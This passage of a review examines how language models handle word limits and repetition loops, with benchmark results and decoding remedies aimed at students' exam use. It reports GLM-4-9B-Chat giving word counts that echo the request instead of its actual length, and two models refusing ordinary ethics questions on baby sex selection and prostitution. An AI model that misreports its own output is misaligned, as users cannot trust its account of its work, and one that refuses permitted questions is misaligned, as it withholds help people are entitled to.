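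Zhang and colleagues penalise short answers more heavily than long ones because a reader can delete extra text. That makes sense for someone with time to edit. But a student with six minutes who needs 50 words and gets 100 has to read them all before choosing what to delete, whereas 45 words would probably do. The score is therefore a fair measure of obedience, but it poorly reflects how much an answer of the wrong length harms a student in an exam.

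Of the 26 models, 23 averaged below 60 when given an exact target length, while 19 averaged above 90 when given a maximum length. The table shows five of the models, all since superseded.

| Model | Average miss, exact target | Score, exact target | Score, cap | Score, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
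| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

These averages include requests for thousands of words, so they overstate how hard exact targets are at exam lengths. At 128 words or fewer, only 8 of the 26 models scored below 60, and o3-mini stayed above 80. At 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40.

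The averages may also overstate how well models obey caps. Half of the caps in the benchmark are 512 words or more, and a model that would have written 400 words anyway meets those caps without adjusting its length. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will obey a 50-word cap.

Nineteen of the models scored lowest on summaries. In a separate test, 21 models followed length instructions less closely as the text in the prompt grew from under 1,000 words to over 5,000, which could affect exam questions that come with a long source extract. In Chinese, nearly all the models did worse and most tended to write too much.

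### Models' estimates of their own length

Models miss length targets partly because they miscount the words they have written. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to end its answer with a word count, then compared that count with the real one. Models tended to write too much at the shorter targets and too little at the longer ones. In both cases, the count they gave was closer to the target than the real length was.

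GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported word counts that matched the instruction even when its answers were a different length. It seems to have based the counts on the instruction rather than on the answers. This would also explain the wrong word counts that Open University staff saw in AI-assisted coursework.

The experiment doesn't prove that misjudging length causes the misses. A model might have a reasonable internal estimate of its answer's length and still report the requested number because that is the most likely text to follow. Using a probe, Merzouk and colleagues found a usable length signal inside a model. The examples plotted in LIFEBench also have targets above 128 words, which is longer than most five-mark answers.

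Reasoning models can work around the problem by counting words in the trace. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer in its trace, counted the words and rewrote the draft if the count was wrong. This partly fixed the 16-word answers but failed on longer ones. Switching on reasoning raised Claude's exact-target score from 55.4 to 61.3 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0. Drafting and counting also take time, so a student may wait longer for an answer with an exact target, even if the answer is shorter.

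### Word caps in newer models

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) provide more recent figures on short caps in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, a study of political bias. They asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with caps of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words and with no length instruction. Each model answered each question five times per condition, so most of the means below cover 140 answers.

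| Model | Cap 50 | Cap 100 | Cap 200 | Cap 1,000 | No length instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 94 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 96 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 92 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 92 | 168 | 587 | 382 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43 | 86 | 163 | 571 | 373 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 88 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41 | 83 | 143 | 442 | 317 |
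| Grok 4 | 36 | 63 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

Under every word cap, each model's mean answer length was below the limit. With no length instruction, the means ranged from 181 to 441 words, which take 45 to 110 seconds to read at about 240 words a minute. A 100-word cap would have cut the reading time of an average Claude answer by 82 seconds and that of an average Grok answer by about 30.

Some answers can exceed the limit even when the mean is below it. If half of Claude's answers to the 50-word prompts had 44 words and half had 54, the mean would be 49, but half the answers would be over the limit. Means of 36 or 41 words leave more room for variation. A student who needs to stay under a strict limit could ask for slightly fewer words and then count the words in the answer.

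The 1,000-word cap made answers longer, the opposite of what the short caps did. All eight models wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with it as with no length instruction, apparently because they treated the number as a sign of the length wanted. A student who copies a generous limit from an exam paper into the prompt may therefore get a longer answer than by leaving it out.

Some models wrote far less than the limit allowed. Grok 4, for example, averaged 107 words under the 200-word cap. Shorter answers save reading time, but an answer that stays under the cap could still lose marks if the question needs 180 words for full marks.

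Two of the models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly refused a question about choosing a baby's sex. Gemma also refused one about prostitution in all six conditions. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had to drop 75 of 6,720 responses because of refusals. That is only about 1%, but a law or ethics student could easily meet either subject in an exam.

### Vague requests

The students at Leicester who typed "be brief" used the least dependable kind of length instruction. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which changes to a prompt make a model write less. They started with how-to questions, such as how to cook an omelette. A language model edited each question by adding, removing or replacing one idea at a time, and a program checked whether the answer to the edited question had fewer than 50 words.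 The editing model was told that the aim was to enforce a word limit, but not what the limit was. A language model then used about 2,500 edits for each tested model to list the strategies that worked and those that failed.

According to all the lists for seven models from Google and OpenAI, a direct word count works if it is low. Most of the lists describe "brief", "concise" or "short" as unreliable when used alone. For GPT-5, these words worked when they were attached to a definite unit, such as "a short paragraph". For o4-mini, "one-word answer" worked because it leaves little to interpret. Asking for bullet points didn't limit the length, since each bullet could be long.

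A language model wrote these lists as summaries, without a success rate for each phrase, but another model using them predicted with 87% to 97% accuracy whether an edit would bring an answer under 50 words. When the editing model followed the list for GPT-5, it brought answers under the limit for 86% of prompts within four edits, compared with 33% without the list. For GPT-4o the improvement was smaller, from 30% to 49%. Both tests used a whole list at once, so they can't show how much better "at most 40 words" works than "be brief".

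The 50-word threshold also distorts some of the advice. Requests for 100 words appear as failures in several lists, but a 90-word answer obeys such a request and fails only the hidden test. The list for GPT-5-mini includes a range of 50 to 75 words among the instructions the model ignores, but any answer in that range fails the test. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's results show that caps of 100 and 200 words do work. The seven lists also aren't fully independent, because those for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano are almost identical in wording.

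The finding about vague words holds despite these problems, but it shows only that vague requests don't reliably produce very short answers. They may still make answers shorter. An answer that shrank from 400 words to 120 after "be brief" would count as a failure here, although it would save a student more than a minute.

### When models stop obeying

#### Long reasoning traces

Models seem more likely to miss instructions when they reason at length. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added instructions to 420 maths problems, from primary school to competition level, and tested 23 open reasoning models. One instruction was to answer in fewer than 500 words. Others concerned the language, punctuation, keywords or opening and closing phrases. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in a prompt 50.7% of the time. The results combine length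 instructions with the other types, so they are only indirect evidence about word limits.

Fu and colleagues sorted the reasoning traces of three models by length and found that compliance fell in all three as the traces grew. Difficulty could explain this, because hard problems produce long traces and may also make the model less likely to follow the format. The researchers therefore lengthened a small model's traces artificially by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop reasoning. Compliance on the easiest problems declined steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight.

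Researchers suspected that the instruction had become too distant from the answer, so they repeated it at the end of the reasoning trace. Qwen3-32B then followed all its instructions 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A smaller model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, dropped from 51.9% to 30.0% correct. Students can't insert text into a hidden trace, but they can ask for a shorter version afterwards. This doesn't change the original reasoning, but it takes another prompt.

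LIFEBench's results partly conflict with this, since its three best models on exact targets all used reasoning. Both results can be true if the effect depends on what the reasoning contains. A model that counts words in its reasoning gets closer to the target, while one that spends thousands of tokens on algebra may stop following the word limit. Most five-mark explanations need little of the second kind of reasoning.

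#### Many instructions at once

Each extra instruction lowers the chance that a model will follow them all. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it will follow all three of three instructions 73% of the time and all six of six 53% of the time.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 constraints, including word-count targets between 40 and 60 words. A program checked every constraint. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every model had had a 41% chance of meeting each constraint, models would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so stronger models and easier constraints probably account for most of the cases where models met all eight.

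GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models in the study, had less than a 50% chance of meeting every constraint when given seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six constraints, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer. Many of the constraints, such as avoiding a common letter throughout or putting sentences in order of length, were much odder than anything in an exam prompt, so a student who asks for 80 words, British spelling and no bullet points should expect better results.

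Compliance with structural constraints, such as the number of sentences, fell about twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary constraints. Over the whole experiment, models produced the right number of sentences 54% of the time but avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time. A model can avoid a word by choosing another whenever it comes up, but it has to keep track of a count until the end. An exact word target also requires counting, so it is probably among the first instructions that models will stop following when a prompt contains many.

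Some failures came from the test settings. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its token limit from 4,096 to 16,384, because its reasoning had been using up the tokens needed for the answer.

#### Competing requests and long conversations

Even a few other requests in a prompt can conflict with a word limit. In their list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kalibhat and colleagues warn that the model may neglect a word count if the same edit also changes the tone, audience or content. The exam equivalent would be "explain fully, with examples, in at most 50 words". No published rate shows how often models miss the limit in such cases. Vasileva tested a different conflict, using prompts that banned a letter and also required a word containing it. Models kept the required word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. If models also favour concrete content over a length limit,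 they might include the examples and exceed 50 words.

The closest evidence on long conversations comes from tutoring. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes how the tutoring company Polygence built a tutor on GPT-4 and spent months refining its prompts, but couldn't consistently stop it from sending "wall-of-text" replies. In later tests with simulated students, most standard models averaged 150 to 300 words per turn, compared with 72 for the company's human tutors. The human tutors were speaking on video calls, which may partly explain their shorter turns. Polygence also has an interest in showing that its own model does better.

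None of this tests whether an 80-word cap in the first message still holds at the twentieth question. Repeating the cap with every question is safest, since it takes only a few seconds and keeps the cap close to the answer.

### What shorter answers leave out

A model that obeys a length limit can lose marks if it leaves out content that would earn them. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, a professional debater listed up to seven main arguments for each side of each question. A language model recorded which of these arguments each answer made, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of two people. All eight models covered a larger share of the arguments when the word limit was higher, but even at 1,000 words, none covered more than 58.4%.

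The arguments that remained also got less explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used roughly 6 words per argument under the 50-word cap and 21 with no length instruction. These estimates combine the mean answer lengths in the table with each argument's share of the text, which was about 12% in the capped answers and 5% in the uncapped ones. Six words are seldom enough to explain a point rather than just name it, and an examiner may want the explanation.

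The points a model keeps also vary from one answer to the next. Only 13% to 22% of the arguments, depending on the model, appeared in at least half of that model's answers at every cap from 50 to 200 words. A student who asks for a shorter version may therefore get different facts, not just a tighter wording of the same ones. Every model also prioritized libertarian and left-wing arguments over their opposites, which could matter in an essay that has to present both sides.

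Across all the lengths, between 63% and 69% of each model's words advanced an argument. The rest gave a verdict or organised the text, for example by announcing that the issue has two sides. A verdict may earn marks in an essay, but such an announcement rarely will, so an answer can usually be shortened without cutting arguments.

For *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) collected 100 model answers to questions from students learning Python. Fifty came from a run with no word limit. For the other fifty, the prompt told the model to avoid filler and stay within 100 words unless more detail was essential. The unlimited answers were thorough but often included material the student didn't need, which could be confusing. The limited ones were efficient but sometimes left out essential details or whole teaching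 points.

Van Mullem and colleagues chose the two sets to train an automatic marker to recognise two known faults, not to test the effect of length, and they give no separate average score for each set. The limit was also softer than an exam's because it allowed an exception for essential detail. The comparison is consistent with what the Florida instructors noticed when GPT-4 shortened its exam answers, but it can't show how many marks an answer loses under a 100-word limit.

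It also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as extra. One student's program calculated angles in radians but never stored them. A model's answer pointed this out and added that the final distance should be rounded, not cut off at the decimal point. An expert gave the answer 4 out of 5 because the reference answer didn't mention rounding. But the assignment asked for a rounded distance, and the student's code would have got this wrong, so the extra sentence would have helped the student.

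### Counting and training methods

Models can hit a target length more reliably if they print a countdown before each word instead of relying on their internal sense of length. It is simpler to have a program count the words in the finished answer and prompt the model again if there are too many. A student taking a typed exam might be able to do this with the word counter in the exam software.

Asking again helps less than simple probability suggests. If an answer has a 30% chance of meeting all the constraints and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Vasileva tried five attempts with three models and got only about two-fifths of the expected improvement. The five answers were nearly always different, but they tended to fail in the same way. Claude 4.6 Opus's success rate fell below 50% at five constraints when it had five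 attempts, compared with three constraints when it had one.

Asking the model to check and revise its answer raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but left Claude 4.7 Opus's unchanged. Asking for a plan before writing had no consistent benefit. In an exam, a second attempt also takes time. The Hungarian students averaged 32 seconds per prompt, so if an answer runs 50 words over the student's own word limit, skipping the extra words is quicker than asking for a new version.

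One way to train a model to control length is to add length instructions to the comparisons used in post-training, so that an answer that breaks the limit loses to one that keeps it. The preferred length then depends on the prompt, so the model doesn't learn that shorter is always better, as it would with a general length penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that most work on such methods has focused on short limits, which are the ones that matter for exams.

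Training a model to write long texts can make it worse at meeting other length targets. The two LongWriter models, which had extra training in writing long texts, scored 22 and 32 points higher than their base models at the 8,192-word setting. But across all exact targets, the LongWriter version of Llama 3.1 8B missed the requested length by 102% on average, compared with 70% for the ordinary chat version.

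Perczel and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on transcripts of human tutoring, and both models' replies became shorter and closer to the tutors' average length. The training changed the models' usual length without any instruction from the student, but it wouldn't help someone who wants 50 words for one question and 300 for the next.

Fu and colleagues found that a shorter limit on how much a small reasoning model could write during training made it slightly better at following instructions but much worse at maths. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed all its instructions 19.1% of the time and averaged 28.7% on maths tests. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%.

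### "Be brief" and a word cap in an exam prompt

Consider two versions of the kidney question that differ only in the last sentence:

> Explain how the kidneys respond when a person is dehydrated. (5 marks) Be brief.

> Explain how the kidneys respond when a person is dehydrated. (5 marks) Write at most 80 words.

The second version sets a cap of 80 words. With caps of 50 and 100 words, Grok 4 averaged 36 and 63 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49 and 94, so answers to the 80-word prompt would probably average between 50 and 80 words and take 12 to 20 seconds to read. The 48-word answer to this question shows that such a cap leaves room for all five marks, although the model might use some of its words on an introduction.

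The length of the first version's answer is harder to predict. It might be 60 words or 250, depending on the model and how it handles "brief". The student would need about a minute to read 250 words and would still have to choose what to copy.

Researchers have measured how much a numeric cap shortens answers compared with no length instruction, and the resulting loss of arguments, but they used debate questions rather than exam questions. They have also found that numbers are more reliable than vague words at getting answers below 50 words. No one has measured the difference in length or marks between answers to the same exam question when the prompt says "be brief" and when it sets an 80-word cap. An experiment could measure both by giving each prompt to several models many times and having examiners mark the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

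## Theory and experiments on repeated text

A word limit only helps if the model stops writing, and a model in a loop may not stop until the software cuts it off. Researchers can explain fairly well why loops continue but disagree about why they start. Most of their measurements come from web text, Wikipedia or maths problems, and none seem to come from exam essays.

### Repetition in early models

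Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made loops a well-known problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave OpenAI's text predictor GPT-2 the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.7% of the continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.3% of human texts.

Drawing each token at random from the model's full probabilities cut the rate of repetitive continuations to 0.2%, but the text became incoherent because this method kept picking very unlikely tokens. The paper proposed top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.95. With that threshold, 0.4% of continuations were repetitive and the text made more sense. Top-p sampling is still common, although it can also keep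 a model in a loop that has already begun.

Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is less of a problem when the input largely determines the output, as in translation. GPT-2, by contrast, could continue a web page in almost any direction. A five-mark explanation falls between these two cases, since the question fixes most of the content but not the wording.

Many later chat models loop much less than GPT-2 did, probably in part because of better instruction data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) measured repetition as the share of adjacent token pairs that had already appeared in the text. If each word is one token, "the cat sat and the cat slept" has six pairs and scores 17%, because one pair, "the cat", is a repeat. The researchers sorted the text in each of five collections by this score, divided each collection into six parts and trained a GPT-2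 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitively.

They then gave Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model, extra training on two instruction sets. One was Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, and they built the other from Wikipedia articles.

| Extra training | Repeated pairs in the training text | Repeated pairs in the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
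| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia set | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia set | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Alpaca also differs from Wikipedia in that its answers are mostly short, so Llama 2 may have learned when to stop as well as how to avoid repetition. Li and colleagues found stronger evidence that repetition in the training data matters. When they hid some of the repeated phrases from GPT-2 during training, it repeated itself much less afterwards. In one model family, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters but only a little beyond that, and the model with 66 billion still repeated itself often.

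The training text may not fully explain repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts this explanation with one that attributes repetition to copying circuits inside the trained network. The two overlap, since repetition in the training text affects how those circuits form. According to the paper, the question remained open because nobody had compared a wide range of independently trained models in the same way.

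### Why each repetition makes the next more likely

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. The word "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone, because the model can copy the earlier sentence. The researchers fed a model 3,000 sentences, some from books and Wikipedia and some made of random words, and repeated each up to 100 times. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off.

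With repetition, probability rose fastest for sentences that were already probable. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which are easy to repeat, and then always picks the most probable continuation.

Small increases in the probability of repeating each token matter because a sentence has many tokens. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculate a loop's chance of continuing by multiplying these probabilities. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model repeats each with a probability of 99%. The chance of another full copy is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the chance of ten more copies is 13%. If the probability per token rises to 99.9%, those chances become 98% and 82%.

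Top-p sampling can make it impossible for a model to escape a repetition loop. Suppose the next token in the loop has a probability of 92% and the threshold is 0.9. That token reaches the threshold alone, so top-p discards all the others, and the 8% chance of writing something new becomes zero. Chen and Wang call this a lock. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 82.3% is enough to cause a lock.

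Researchers tested eleven open models by feeding them up to 200 copies of a passage. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the model could only continue the repetition at every token in the last ten copies for between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the test. Without top-p, this happened for none of them. Because the researchers supplied the copies, these figures measure how hard it is to leave a long loop, not how often one starts. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some of their parameters removed, also found that the probabilities of repeated tokens quickly approached their maximum.

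### Loops on contest maths problems

Severe looping returned with reasoning models. Their traces often restate facts, check earlier steps and start again, so they have many chances to repeat the same text. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Students get three hours for each 15-problem paper, or 12 minutes per problem. The models had no time limit but could use up to 30,000 tokens per response, which would take about nine minutes at the speed Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6 Astra.

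The table gives the share of greedy responses that met each of three definitions of a loop. The researchers mainly used the first. The others change the length of the repeated sequence or the number of times it must appear. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 89% |
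| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 64% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% | – |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% | – |

The last column shows why the definition has to be strict. When the researchers read responses that met only the loosest definition, nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that used the same algebraic expression in several steps. But a strict definition misses loops in which the wording changes. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes traces that repeat the same argument but are not caught by methods designed for simple repeated phrases.

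Within each family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning that they were trained on the traces of a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. The teacher looped in 4% of its responses and its smallest student in 30%. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

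Harder problems also led to more loops. The researchers compared the five easiest and five hardest problems from each paper, ranked by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. Only the Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

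These percentages are less precise than 1,200 responses per model would normally give, because with greedy decoding the 20 responses to each problem are much the same. Each model has closer to 60 independent results. Most of the differences between models are large enough to remain clear despite this. In two of the families, smaller models also looped more than larger ones, and students more than their teacher, on 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

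### How learning errors cause loops

A model can get stuck repeating itself because the correct next step is harder to learn than a restatement. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the teacher's traces take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. The student learns the restatement easily but can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, so training spreads the 0.7 probability evenly over all five steps, giving each 0.14. The restatement keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it, returns to the same point and picks it again. With the teacher, greedy decoding would pick the correct step, which has probability 0.7.

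Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion and tested it with an artificial task. A small model had to travel from a starting point to a junction with five branches and follow the right one to its end. Its training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30%. With greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of runs, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, the right one was easier to learn and the loops disappeared.

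Something similar happened in a real trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B. An AIME problem paired twelve letters into six alphabetically ordered words, and the model had to find the probability that the last word contained G. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in order. The researchers took the text from just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged the continuations and found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's but only 1 of the student's.

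Loops can also arise when every step is easy to learn. In another version of the task, the training examples contained random choices among the five branches, with a return to the start after each dead end. The model should have learned a probability of 20% for each branch, but suppose it gave one branch 22%. Random sampling would still try all five, but greedy decoding would take the 22% branch every time, even after it had led to a dead end.

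The model could still escape if its small errors changed at random between visits, but they tended to persist. The same branch had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and greedy decoding reached the goal in only 44% of runs. Greedy decoding never chose the second most probable branch, yet that branch also stayed the same on 60% of visits, so the model wasn't just copying its previous choices.

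A real trace on another AIME problem followed this pattern. OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake about the sum of some digits, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake about five more times. Unlike the model that kept restating a fact about letters, it did new algebra at each step, but it always took the same approach.

Once a loop begins, the repeated text makes it harder for the model to leave. In the branch task, the researchers replaced one training example in 1,000 with a pure loop between the start and the junction. This barely changed the model's early choices, but after several returns to the start, the probability of another return approached 100%. A few pages that repeat a line many times could have the same effect in real training text. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the small models after learning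 of a technical error. The real traces are consistent with both mechanisms but don't prove that either caused the loops.

### Why a higher temperature leaves answers too long

Temperature has a large effect on the choice between the restatement, which has a probability of 30%, and the five steps, which have 14% each. At a temperature of 0.2, the restatement's probability rises to 90%, and the model has a 35% chance of choosing it ten times in a row. The probability stays at 30% at a temperature of 1, where the model would choose the restatement ten times in a row less than once in 100,000 attempts.

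However, the model still hasn't learned which step is right, and at a temperature of 1 it picks the correct one 14% of the time. If every other choice returns it to the same point, it needs about seven attempts on average, while the teacher needs 1.4. The model no longer loops, but the extra attempts still take time.

In a version of the artificial task that included some exploration of wrong branches, the model's responses at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal 72% of the time, while the perfect learner nearly always did. When the model's only errors were small differences between equally good branches, its responses were almost exactly the right length. Raising the temperature therefore works well for small errors but leaves much of the harm from large ones.

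Pipis and colleagues saw this in real models too. At higher temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students largely stopped looping but still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B. In an exam, the extra length would mostly mean a longer wait.

### Loops in chat models and prose

The best recent counts for ordinary chat models come from *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three small chat models without reasoning training. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, which are much closer to everyday settings than greedy decoding. A response counted as a loop only if it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. An AI judge labelled the responses that reached the limit, and people checked its labels for the test prompts.

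| Model | Loops, mostly maths, reasoning and instructions | Loops, programming and medicine | Median start of loop, mostly maths, reasoning and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 3.2% | 0.2% | about token 820 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 1.1% | about token 1,140 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.6% | 1.1% | about token 410 |

The starting points follow from the paper's figures for the number of tokens between the start of the loop and the limit. They suggest that short answers are less likely to loop, since an 80-word answer has about 107 tokens and would normally end well before most of these loops began. However, no one has tested whether asking for 80 words prevents loops, and a model that doesn't stop at the natural end of its answer could still start repeating itself.

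The format of the answer also seems to matter. Chen and Wang ran models with default settings and found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's responses to prompts that called for prose, but in 21% of its responses to those that called for structured output. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. Structured output includes lists and data records, where each entry resembles the one before, so a student who asks for a large table may be more likely to get a loop than one who asks for a paragraph.

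*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes tight loops from soft loops, in which a model keeps numbering a list but gives the same answer for several entries. In an exam answer, for example, a list of six causes of a war might only repeat the same two causes, and a student who glanced only at the numbers could miss the repetition.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found repetitive or incoherent text in 6.8% of open-ended responses, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. The paper links this text to prompts that lack the usual chat formatting and give the model little or no topic, so the rates are probably lower for exam questions.

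Users have reported loops in larger models too. *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, getting stuck in loops with all three hosting companies the user tried. Sometimes the user paid for many tokens and received no answer. The reasoning effort was set to low, so a low setting evidently doesn't rule out loops.

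*Entropy Collapse, Infinite Loops & Counting Failures in Long-Context Generation*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes requests for 200 unrelated words. Its human author produced two endless loops in Chinese with Gemini, an English loop that ended by itself, and another that froze the browser. Gemini drafted the report and misidentified the models in the comparison, so its theory about the cause deserves little weight. Neither post gives a loop rate, and people who have no trouble rarely write to a forum, so the posts show only that these loops can happen.

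Low temperatures increased looping in GPT-2's prose as well as in AIME solutions, and larger models looped less in both ordinary text and maths, so these tendencies probably apply to essays too. The looping rates of 30% and 76% don't apply to essays, because they come from small models that used greedy decoding and wrote traces of up to 30,000 tokens. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, chat models without reasoning training hardly looped even on the same AIME problems.

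An essay question also rarely has one hard step that blocks all progress. A model that fails to produce a fourth cause of a war can still write the conclusion, but it can't complete a proof without the key step. A reasoning model could still loop in its hidden trace while planning the essay. None of these counts covers the large commercial models that most students use.

### Stopping a loop when time is short

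Developers, and students who run open models, can change the decoding settings. Raising the temperature takes no extra step during the exam, but it can leave a reasoning model with a long trace. A very high temperature also makes the model sample more of the unlikely tokens that made GPT-2's text incoherent.

Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A weak penalty may have no effect on an established loop. According to Chen and Wang, with a top-p threshold of 0.9, a model still always picks the loop token after 2 is subtracted from its raw score if the token's original probability was at least 98.5%. A strong penalty can damage normal writing. The kidney answer uses "water" three times and "ADH" twice, and penalising those words could push the model towards worse ones. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a penalty setting of 1.15 or more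 reduced repetition in several cases, but at 1.30 a model changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

A penalty called DRY, common in software for running open models, targets repeated sequences instead of single words. Its default formula subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(*M*−2) from a token's score, where *M* is the number of preceding tokens that match an earlier passage. A ten-token match lowers the token's score by 70 points, enough to end almost any loop. But the count restarts at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, to protect formatting. If the longest stretch between those marks is six tokens, the penalty cannot exceed 4.3 points. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in Chen and Wang's tests had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

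DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by between 2.5 and 14.2 percentage points. Chen and Wang propose counting how often the same continuation has occurred, regardless of the marks between the copies. Adding this count to DRY cut the number of structured responses that looped until the limit from 150 in 1,800 to none. Using the count instead of DRY's length formula left one such response and preserved the model's accuracy, but the model's lists contained fewer new items.

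Retraining can reduce loops without using any of the student's exam time, but the student can benefit only by choosing a model that loops less. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificially repeated sentences to make each further copy about half as probable as the last. The model then repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text just as well, but it had only 750 million parameters. In the branch task, Pipis and colleagues eliminated loops under greedy decoding by training on examples that favoured unvisited branches. They also suggest adding hints to the teacher model's traces wherever the student model struggles, but they haven't tested this on real reasoning models.

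Loop detection can save about a minute of waiting. De Negri and colleagues tested a simple program that measures how much of the recent text is repeated. It caught at least 93% of the loops, typically 148 to 231 tokens after they began. At 54 tokens a second, that is three to four seconds, while a typical loop left to run to the limit would last 55 to 68 seconds.

The researchers also trained probes to detect a coming loop from a model's internal state. Of the loops it caught, the basic probe gave its first alarm before the loop started in 59% and 66% of cases for two of the three models, but in only 26% for Mistral. An early warning saves a student only a few seconds more than the simple program does. It could be more useful to a developer who wants to steer the model away from the loop, though the researchers did not try this.

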